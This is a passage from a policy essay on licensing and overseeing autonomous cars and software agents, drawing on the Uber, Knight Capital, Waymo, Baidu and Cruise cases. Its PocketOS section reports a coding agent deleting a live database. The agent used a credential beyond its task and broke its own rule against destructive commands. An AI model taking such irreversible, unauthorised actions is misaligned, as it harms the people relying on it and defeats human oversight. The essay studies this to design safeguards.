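| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
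| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle directly ahead; could no longer steer round it; held back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looked up at the road |
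| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switched off as the operator took over | Took the steering wheel |
| 0 | | Car hit the woman at 39 mph |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system had detected the woman in good time but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was moving steadily across the road. It also didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

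Uber had introduced the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began. If the system still couldn't avoid a collision within its braking limits after that second, it would sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

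An operator relying on the alert had a T of 0.2 seconds, too short for anyone to meet the condition. The NTSB calculated that an operator watching the road would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber's design therefore depended entirely on the operator seeing the danger without the software's help.

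Phone records showed that a television programme was streaming on the operator's phone throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

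The company had removed several other protections. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. With the standard braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfectly working sensors and was testing its own product, but a British research centre repeated the scenario on a closed track with a dummy, and the car again either avoided a collision or slowed significantly.

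About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. The second employee had noted unusual events on a laptop, and the remaining operator now had to note them on a tablet as well as watch the road. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had reason to expect phone use, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the others.

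The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. The company's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, also contributed, as did Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

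Arizona had not required Uber to apply for permission to test self-driving cars with an operator inside. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application with a plan for inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. A competent reviewer could have found the problem by asking how long the operator had between the alert and a collision.

Uber later ended the one-second delay, put a second employee back in the car and installed cameras that sent an immediate alert when an operator looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the woman, so the outcome would not have depended on an operator who looked up only in the last second.

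### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote about 30 hours later. Crane says the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it found that a login didn't match.

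The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a credential and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its user to delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the live data without requiring confirmation. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. Crane said the whole event took nine seconds.

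The newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, but their bookings were no longer in the system. Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Much of this rests on Crane's word. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* relied on his post, so it doesn't independently confirm the nine seconds or the path the agent took. Crane was also in a dispute with both suppliers and had contacted lawyers. He wrote more about their failings than about PocketOS's own, which included keeping a powerful credential where the agent could read it and having no recent backup elsewhere.

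The evidence that the data was recovered is stronger. When Crane wrote the post, Railway still couldn't say whether it could retrieve the data. Railway's chief executive later told Crane that the company had recovered it, and Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, and had announced new safeguards. MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* also reports that the data was restored, after a disruption of more than 30 hours. Accounts that describe the data as permanently lost are therefore wrong, although the deletion did disrupt business for PocketOS's customers that Saturday.

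Crane's post emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation from the record available to it, which may not match the real cause. The confession does suggest that the agent's instructions contained a rule against destructive commands, which evidently did not stop it.

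Nobody at PocketOS had a realistic chance to intervene during those nine seconds. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, which is quick for a person but about 67 times as long as the deletion took. This turned out not to be decisive because the deletion could still be undone after the nine seconds, though neither Crane nor Railway seems to have known that at the time. Railway has since broadened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, and with such a delay, a response within ten minutes is easily fast enough. An authority can often do more by lengthening T in this way than by asking people to react faster.

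### Who answers when nobody could have intervened

In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged only the person in the car. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In 2020, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

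In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failure, even when that human had little control over it. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who had been supervising it suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable instruments. Much of the public discussion centred on the pilots' mistakes.

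Elish's argument fits the Tempe crash only partly, because the operator was not powerless. She had been told not to use a phone, and if she had watched the road she would have had two to four seconds to react. It is fair to hold her responsible for that. But Uber chose to rely on one person's unbroken attention, removed the car's other protections, and rarely checked whether that person was watching the road. Punishing only the operator gives the next company little reason to design the job differently.

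Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which isn't yet fully in force, divides criminal responsibility according to when an authorised car asks the person in the driving seat to take over:

- Before the request, the person isn't criminally responsible for the driving.
- After the request, a set transition period begins, and that protection continues while it runs.
- Once the person takes control, or the period ends without their doing so, they have a driver's ordinary responsibilities.

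To be authorised, a car must give the person a request to take over that they can perceive, allow them enough time to respond, and respond safely if they don't take over. A manufacturer therefore can't shift the blame by sounding an alarm 0.2 seconds before a crash. The Act doesn't specify the length of this transition period in seconds. If regulators based it on the average driver, many slower people would become legally responsible for a car before they had control of it.

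The protection wouldn't have covered the Uber operator, because it applies to cars that the authorities have approved to drive without anyone monitoring them, and the operator's job was to monitor a system still under development. Safety drivers and other live monitors need a separate rule, which a licence can supply. Before deployment, the licence holder should state which failures it expects monitors to catch and show, using measured response times that include those of the slowest monitors, that they can catch them in time. If it can't, the licence should hold it responsible for the harm, whether or not the monitor was watching.

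The same rule would suit software. If an agent can delete a database in nine seconds, the employee who started the agent shouldn't take the blame for failing to stop it. The employee may still be at fault for an earlier mistake, such as leaving a powerful credential in a file the agent could read, because there was plenty of time to avoid that.

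## Limits and fallbacks that work without a human

An AI agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live data in nine seconds. Agents that can do this need protections that act faster than a human overseer can. A licence can require six such protections, each of which limits a different kind of harm.

| Protection | Harm it limits | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A check before each action | A single forbidden action, such as a refund to a new card | Permitted actions taken for bad reasons |
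| Caps on amount and rate | Small errors that add up | Errors below the caps |
| A delay before irreversible steps | Errors that somebody notices during the delay | Errors nobody looks for, and harm from waiting |
| Recoverable backups | Lost or corrupted data | Leaked data, and disruption until the data is back |
| Automatic shut-off | Faults that continue or spread | Damage before the shut-off triggers |
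| A fallback | Carrying on without safe guidance | Harm from stopping |

Backups must sit where the agent's credentials can't reach them, which PocketOS's did not. Caps and a shut-off work best together, because they put a ceiling on the loss:

worst loss = largest action × most actions per hour × hours until shut-off

If the shop's agent can refund at most $50 at a time and 20 times an hour, and a shut-off stops it within two hours, the shop can lose at most $2,000 in refunds. The loss is unlimited if there is no limit on the refund size, the number of refunds per hour, or the time before shut-off.

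A shut-off that triggers too easily interrupts legitimate refunds, and staff might learn to switch the agent back on without checking why it stopped. Suppose the agent normally pays an average of five refunds an hour, at random times, over an eight-hour day. Triggering the shut-off on the twelfth refund in an hour would stop the agent about 16 times a year when nothing was wrong. Waiting for the fifteenth would reduce this to less than once a year and risk only another $150. Real requests come in bursts, for instance after a faulty batch of goods, so the shop should test any threshold on its past records first.

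### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Stockbrokers met this problem early, because their software can send thousands of orders before anyone has read the first. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers with direct access to the exchanges. A broker's controls must block two kinds of order before they reach the market:

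- orders that would take a customer, or the whole firm, past a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that look like mistakes, because the price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier orders

The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a routine update. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the server without the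 new code, the setting switched Power Peg back on.

Power Peg had originally stopped trading once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that triggered this stop and did not retest Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each order.

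Knight had safeguards, but none that could stop orders as they left the firm. One control rejected prices more than 9.5 per cent away from the market, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million for every second of the episode, so at that pace an enforced limit would have triggered in less than a second. Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving the server with those going in. Such a check would have shown millions of orders coming out for the 212 that went in.

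Knight's senior staff did notice the positions growing when the market opened, on a monitoring screen that showed trades only after they had happened. The screen gave no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect, so they looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and this switched on Power Peg there too. Knight's systems had also sent 97 automatic emails about an error involving Power Peg, starting at 8:01 that morning, but nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

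Rule 15c3-5 had been fully in force for eight months by then. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. The chief executive had signed a certificate, but because of a drafting error, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. One failure can't show how many others the rule has prevented, but it suggests that an authority shouldn't accept a list of controls or an executive's signature as proof. The authority should instead ask the holder to send a runaway series of actions through a test copy of the system and show that the copy stops.

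### When stopping is the danger

Knight Capital should have disconnected at once, because a broker that stops sending orders does little further harm to the market. But a stopped car can still cause harm, depending on where it stops. California's rules use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable stop a car should reach when it can't safely finish a trip.

A self-driving car's fallback is usually to pull over. Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their cars do this when they can't reach remote staff in time, according to the office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. As the report points out, this assumes the car can get off the road without the help it requested.

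SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines "minimal risk condition", sets no minimum for how safe the car's stop must be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith says he has spent four years asking for one. Under the standard, a level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, is arguably only level 3. A licence can avoid this dispute by stating where the car may stop. It could require the car to leave the traffic lane whenever it can do so safely, and to stop in the lane only when moving would be more dangerous.

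### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait until someone answers.

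According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had few problems for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, remote staff fell behind, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company counted as needing outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, so some reports were wrong to describe this as 1,500 stranded cars. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. But that percentage would include a car that blocked a junction for half an hour before leaving.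 Waymo would not tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

Waymo's cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. City staff called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, the head of the city's emergency department said at a hearing reported by The Voice of San Francisco. California's new rules require companies to answer within 30 seconds.

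Experts disagreed at first about the cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) cites experts who suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure", in which too many cars needed help at once. Waymo's later account supports Koopman's explanation. Koopman also thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo said it had kept the service running so that passengers could finish their trips. That is a fair reason to let existing trips continue, but not to accept new ones for most of an hour.

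Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address. That is hard to accept after a 40-minute delay to an ambulance. The cars did well on individual crossings, so a licence that measured only successful crossings would have missed the problem.

### How a small rise in requests overwhelms the staff

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their vehicles request remote help, and all seven refused to answer.

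The following figures are therefore illustrative, apart from the numbers of staff and cars. Suppose each request takes an assistant one minute, and the car stands still until the assistant answers. Seventy assistants can handle 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 for each of the 3,000 cars.

| Requests per car per hour of driving | Cars stopped at any moment | Average length of a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | About 50 | 1 minute |
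| 1.3 | About 67 | Just over 1 minute |
| 1.5 | About 200 | 3 minutes |
| 2.0 | About 900 | 13 minutes |
| 3.0 | About 1,600 | 23 minutes |

Below the limit, nearly every stopped car is already getting help. Above it, the staff can keep only 4,200 ÷ r cars moving, where r is the number of requests per car per hour. At two requests an hour, 2,100 cars are moving and 900 are stopped. A rise from 1.3 requests to 1.5, or 15 per cent, triples the number of stopped cars. The queue eventually stops growing only because a stopped car makes no new requests.

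Real queues could be worse than calculated, because the calculation assumes that any assistant can help any car and that stopped cars don't get in each other's way. Smith saw pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during the blackout, so staff may have to free them in a particular order. Assistants in a hurry may also give bad answers. Even without a blackout, according to federal investigators cited in the Markey report, one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it incorrect information.

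An authority could respond by requiring more staff or allowing fewer cars. At three requests an hour, the company would need about 150 assistants for its 3,000 cars, or could run about 1,400 cars with the 70 it has. Either is expensive if the surge comes once a year. The licence could instead let the company run its full fleet on ordinary days, provided it automatically stops accepting new trips when the queue passes a set length. Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should help, although somebody still has to act on it.

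Waymo has also chosen to reduce the number of requests its cars make to human assistants. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company can now tell its cars when a region has lost power, so that they cross dark junctions without asking. This removes a human check in difficult conditions, so an authority should want to know what the check had been achieving, which Waymo has the records to establish. Little is lost if assistants almost always told the cars to go and were right to. But if they often told cars to wait because of something the cars had missed, the change reduces traffic jams at the risk of causing crashes.

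### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped across Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. Baidu had more than 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* said that at least 100 had stopped. Later reports range from 80 to about 200.

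Some robotaxis stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). Other vehicles rear-ended several of them. Police reported no injuries, which was partly luck.

The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* reports that one man told reporters lorries were speeding past on both sides and the emergency button was useless. The car drove itself to the side of the road after he had been in it for nearly two hours. If it could have done that at the start, most of the danger to him was avoidable.

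Two explanations for why the cars stopped have circulated. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), a Chinese technology commentary, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their minimal-risk response of stopping where they were. Carscoops, citing Nikkei Asia, reports an unnamed source's claim that Baidu's engineers had ordered the cars to stop on the spot and collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* describes the second explanation as the investigators' preliminary conclusion and says a final report was due by the end of May.

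The second explanation has somewhat better support, if NOWnews is right about where it came from, but neither is established. Baidu had not disclosed the cause by September, when 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported the service's return to outlying districts. By then China had frozen new robotaxi permits.

Each explanation points to a different weakness. If the cars lost their connection, their fallback was badly designed, because a moving car should be able to reach the roadside without a server. If engineers ordered the cars to stop, the weakness was a command that could stop many cars at once, wherever they were. Authorities usually want the licence holder to have such a command for emergencies, so the licence should say how it works. The command should make each car pull over before it stops and, except in an emergency, should go to a few cars first.

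According to 数智研究社, a draft Chinese national standard finished in June 2026 requires a car to cope using its own systems when communications are unstable or remote help fails.

### Why a fleet needs a different fallback

Stopping in the road may be a tolerable fallback for one car, because other drivers can go round it. Suppose each of 1,000 cars in a city stops in a traffic lane for ten minutes once a month. If the stops are independent, at least one car will be stopped about a fifth of the time, and three will hardly ever be stopped at once. But if the stops share a cause, all 1,000 cars could stop during the same ten minutes and block the city. The number of stops per car is the same in both cases, so a licence that limits only that number would allow both.

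The stops in San Francisco and Wuhan had different triggers, but in both cities the cars relied on something shared that failed. In San Francisco this was the remote staff, and in Wuhan it was probably a server or a command. A good record with 50 cars is therefore weak evidence of how 1,000 would perform, even with identical software. The authority should ask the holder to list everything its cars have in common, including the mobile network, the map, the remote staff and the latest update, and to say what the whole fleet would do if each of them failed on its own.

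The licence can then set limits for the fleet as well as for each car. It might cap the number of cars stopped in traffic lanes in one district at once, and require the company to send no more cars there when the number nears the cap. It could also require cars to move off main roads without any outside connection, since an earthquake could cut off the power, the mobile network and the remote staff together.

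Software agents depend on shared systems even more than cars do. Thousands of them may run on one company's model, and if that model goes offline, they all stop. Suppose the hospital's booking agent fails and clerks have to make its 120 daily changes by hand, at six minutes each. That is 12 hours of work a day, which two clerks could do. If ten hospitals use the same agent and share those two clerks as backup, an outage creates 120 hours of work a day, so a fallback that looks adequate for each hospital alone fails when all ten need it.

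### A safe stop halfway through a transaction

A software agent has no equivalent of a car pulling over, so an automatic shut-off partway through a task can cause the harm that the licence is meant to prevent. For example, to move an appointment, the booking agent has to cancel the old slot, book the new one and tell the patient. If it stops after the first step, the patient has no appointment and doesn't know it.

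Changing the order of the steps removes most of the danger. If the agent books the new slot before it cancels the old one, an interruption leaves the patient with two appointments, which wastes a slot but harms nobody. A licence could require the holder to list the steps of each task and show what happens if the agent stops after each one. If no order is safe, software outside the agent should make the steps take effect together or not at all, as banks do when they move money between two accounts.

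An agent can't always tell whether an action succeeded. If the connection fails just after the shop's agent sends a refund, the agent may pay twice if it tries again, or leave the customer unpaid if it gives up. The usual remedy is to give each refund its own reference number and have the payment provider reject any number it has already processed, so the agent can safely retry with the same number. Knight's server had no such protection against sending the same order thousands of times.

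For the booking agent, the terms might read:

- On a signal to stop, the agent starts no new tasks.
- If it has not yet booked the new slot, it leaves the old appointment in place.
- If it has booked the new slot, it may take up to 30 seconds to finish the remaining steps. After that, the booking system withdraws its access.
- The booking system, not the agent, keeps a record of each step and sends every unfinished case to a clerk.
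- The agent restarts only when a named manager allows it, and at no more than ten changes an hour at first.

Giving the agent 30 seconds to finish is a compromise, because letting it finish is dangerous if somebody has hijacked it. The hospital therefore also needs an emergency stop that withdraws access immediately and leaves clerks to repair whatever was in progress. The slow restart matters because every clinic's delayed changes will be waiting and the fault may still be there.

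### Testing the fallback before promotion

An agent can complete a whole supervised stage without ever using its fallback, so the authority needs a separate test. For the booking agent it could go as follows, on a copy of the system with invented patients:

1. Interrupt the agent before and after every step of a change, including by cutting its connection, and check what each patient is left with.
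2. Send it a runaway series of changes, and measure how many take effect before the shut-off works.
3. Let it ask for help when nobody answers.
4. Stop every copy at once, and time how long the clerks take to clear the cases.
5. Delete the bookings, restore them from the backup, and time that too.
6. Restart everything with a day's requests waiting.

The interruptions need to vary. Software tends to fail in the same way each time, so repeating one interruption three hundred times would prove little more than doing it once.

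Some tests need people from outside the company. Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disaster drills at its testing sites and invite city officials. Such a drill should include calls to the company's emergency line while its staff are already busy, because San Francisco's officials couldn't get through under those conditions.

The fallback should also be tested at the scale of the next stage. Waymo says it introduced its confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they worked in smaller outages, but by December 2025 it had far more cars. Before an authority lets a company go from 100 cars to 1,000, it should see the fallback work for 1,000, in simulation if necessary.

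Tests can themselves cause damage. In October 2011, ten months before its major failure, Knight held a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. When the market opened on Monday, one trading desk was still using the test data by mistake, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm added a test-data check to its checklist for future exercises, but did not examine more broadly whether its systems could stop mistaken orders. A licence should require the holder to keep the agent's caps in force during a test, and to confirm that all test data and test settings are gone before the agent returns to work.

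## Monitoring, restricting and withdrawing a licence

A fallback covers the first minutes of a failure. After that, the authority has to decide whether the agent may keep working and within what limits. It should generally choose the mildest response that deals with the fault.

| Response | Fault it suits |
|---|---|
| More reporting | The authority can't yet tell how serious the problem is |
| Narrower operating domain | The agent fails in particular conditions or cases, such as fog or one class of drug |
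| Smaller fleet or fewer cases | The agent copes until too many copies need help at once |
| Return to an earlier stage | The agent makes errors that a reviewer or safety driver would probably catch |
| Suspension | The holder must repair something before the agent can work safely at all |
| Revocation | The holder can't repair the fault, or the authority can no longer trust its reports |

The wrong response can leave the danger in place. Halving Waymo's fleet would have helped during the San Francisco blackout, when remote staff had more requests than they could handle. It would help much less if the cars failed to recognise pedestrians, because each remaining car would be as dangerous as before. Utah refused its medical board's demand for suspension but later removed one drug from the AI's list, which was a reasonable response to a concern about that drug.

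### Why a regulator needs milder penalties

A regulator that can only revoke a licence may hesitate to do so, because revocation can end a useful service and put people out of work over a fault the company could have fixed. Companies know this, so the threat of revocation may not deter them. Suppose a company can save $1 million by skipping safety checks, and losing its licence would cost it $500 million. If the regulator revokes a licence for only one in 1,000 such breaches, the expected penalty is $500,000, and the company gains by skipping the checks. A temporary cut in its fleet might cost it only $5 million, but if the regulator imposed one for half of these breaches, the expected penalty would be $2.5 million, more than the company would save.

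In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommend that regulators start with persuasion and move to harsher penalties only if it fails, while keeping in reserve the power to close a business.

California's DMV long had few formal options between persuasion and suspension. According to an undated California State Assembly paper, the DMV had taken only two actions against makers of driverless vehicles since the state first allowed such vehicles. The count alone doesn't show whether the DMV was reluctant to act or had little reason to.

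The DMV could also ask a company to change its behaviour. On 10 August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), run driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California* reports that later that month, after two incidents, including a collision with a fire truck, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the city. Cruise agreed, but the request had force mainly because the DMV could suspend its permits.

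The 2026 rules add what Mondaq's *Californian Autonomous Vehicles Get a Revised Regulatory Load* calls "incremental enforcement measures". Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department can limit how many cars a company runs each day in a given area. It can also shorten their hours, keep them off certain roads or out of certain weather, or require a safety driver or other staff in the car. The department's announcement of the rules also lists speed limits. Putting a safety driver back in the car returns the company to an earlier stage without the delay of a new application.

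The DMV must normally give 30 days' notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit. If the cars pose an "imminent hazard", it can act at once. The company may then ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days while the order stays in force. The DMV's director or one of its employees decides the case. The process is quick, but a company that thinks the DMV has misjudged its cars could reasonably want someone independent to decide.

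To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules don't specify how much evidence that takes. The DMV should set the amount when it imposes the restriction, allowing for the fact that evidence accumulates more slowly with a smaller fleet. A company that normally drives 50,000 miles in 50 days would need 100 days to drive the same distance with half its cars.

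One risk of milder powers is that a regulator may keep reducing a fleet that it should take off the road. About six weeks after the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, one of the remaining cars dragged a pedestrian.

### Notices of noncompliance

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless vehicle break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the company to send the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. A company that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

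The deployment rules set no fine for the notice itself. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the DMV's plan to investigate each notice and decide what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict or withdraw its permit. The DMV could also look for patterns by calculating notices per million miles, since companies with deployment permits report their mileage every quarter. It should allow for differences in policing, because cars that drive where more officers patrol will get more notices.

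After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or gives it to a company representative, and the DMV relies on the company to forward it. The officer has to send the DMV a copy only if there was no traffic stop. It is also unclear when a company "receives" a notice left in an empty car. Officers could solve both problems by sending the DMV a copy every time.

### The Cruise suspension

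At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, reaching 7 mph and travelling about 20 feet before it stopped again.

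The woman survived with severe injuries. Cruise later said in a recall notice that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is usually a safer fallback than stopping in a traffic lane, but here it probably made her injuries worse.

Cruise sent staff and contractors to the scene that night, and they took more than 100 photos and videos, according to Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). One contractor photographed a trail of blood. Cruise and GM then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the Public Utilities Commission, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day.

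What those officials learned depended on which agency they worked for:

| Agency | What it learned from Cruise on 3 October |
|---|---|
| DMV | By its own account, a video that ended when the car first stopped; Cruise's staff say they played the full video |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A video that connection problems probably disrupted, then a full copy within hours |
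| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video and, by Cruise's account, a full discussion of the dragging |
| Public Utilities Commission | By Cruise's account, an offer to show the video, which the commission declined |

Cruise's staff had planned to let the "video speak for itself" and then answer any questions. They didn't mention the dragging to the DMV, whose officials hadn't seen it and so had no reason to ask about it. Quinn Emanuel blamed a "myopic focus" on correcting press reports that the Cruise car had hit the woman first.

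The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but it didn't interview the regulators and couldn't establish which video the DMV had seen. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. But the report damages the firm's own clients on the central question, because Cruise's staff admitted they hadn't explained the dragging in their first meetings with regulators.

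The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and asked Cruise for the rest of the footage, which arrived on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. According to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspension had no end date and left the permit for testing with a safety driver in force, which in effect returned Cruise to the first stage.

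The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the crash. It lacked the full footage for the first 11 days and took another 11 to act after receiving it, so Cruise's conduct explains only part of the delay.

The 2026 rules still let the DMV suspend a permit immediately if a company misrepresents safety information. To suspend one immediately because the cars are unsafe, the DMV must now find an "imminent hazard". In 2023 it only had to judge the cars "not safe for the public's operation", so the new test is probably harder to meet. If a similar crash happened today and the company was open about it, the DMV might have to give 30 days' notice before suspending the permit.

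Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide within days and recalled 950 of them. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. Smart Cities Dive reported that the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission had opened investigations. Three penalties followed in 2024:

- Cruise paid $112,500 to settle the Public Utilities Commission's case about the information it had withheld.
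- It agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports.
- It agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000 and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. The three penalties totalled about 0.02 per cent of that sum, so losing the permits surely hurt the company far more than the penalties did. It is harder to judge how much the suspension contributed to the closure. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, but more than a year without driverless service in California probably made it harder for Cruise to compete.

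### Reducing the holder's control over evidence

Cruise held the video and the logs, and its staff decided how to present them. The DMV needs evidence that does not depend on a company volunteering bad news.

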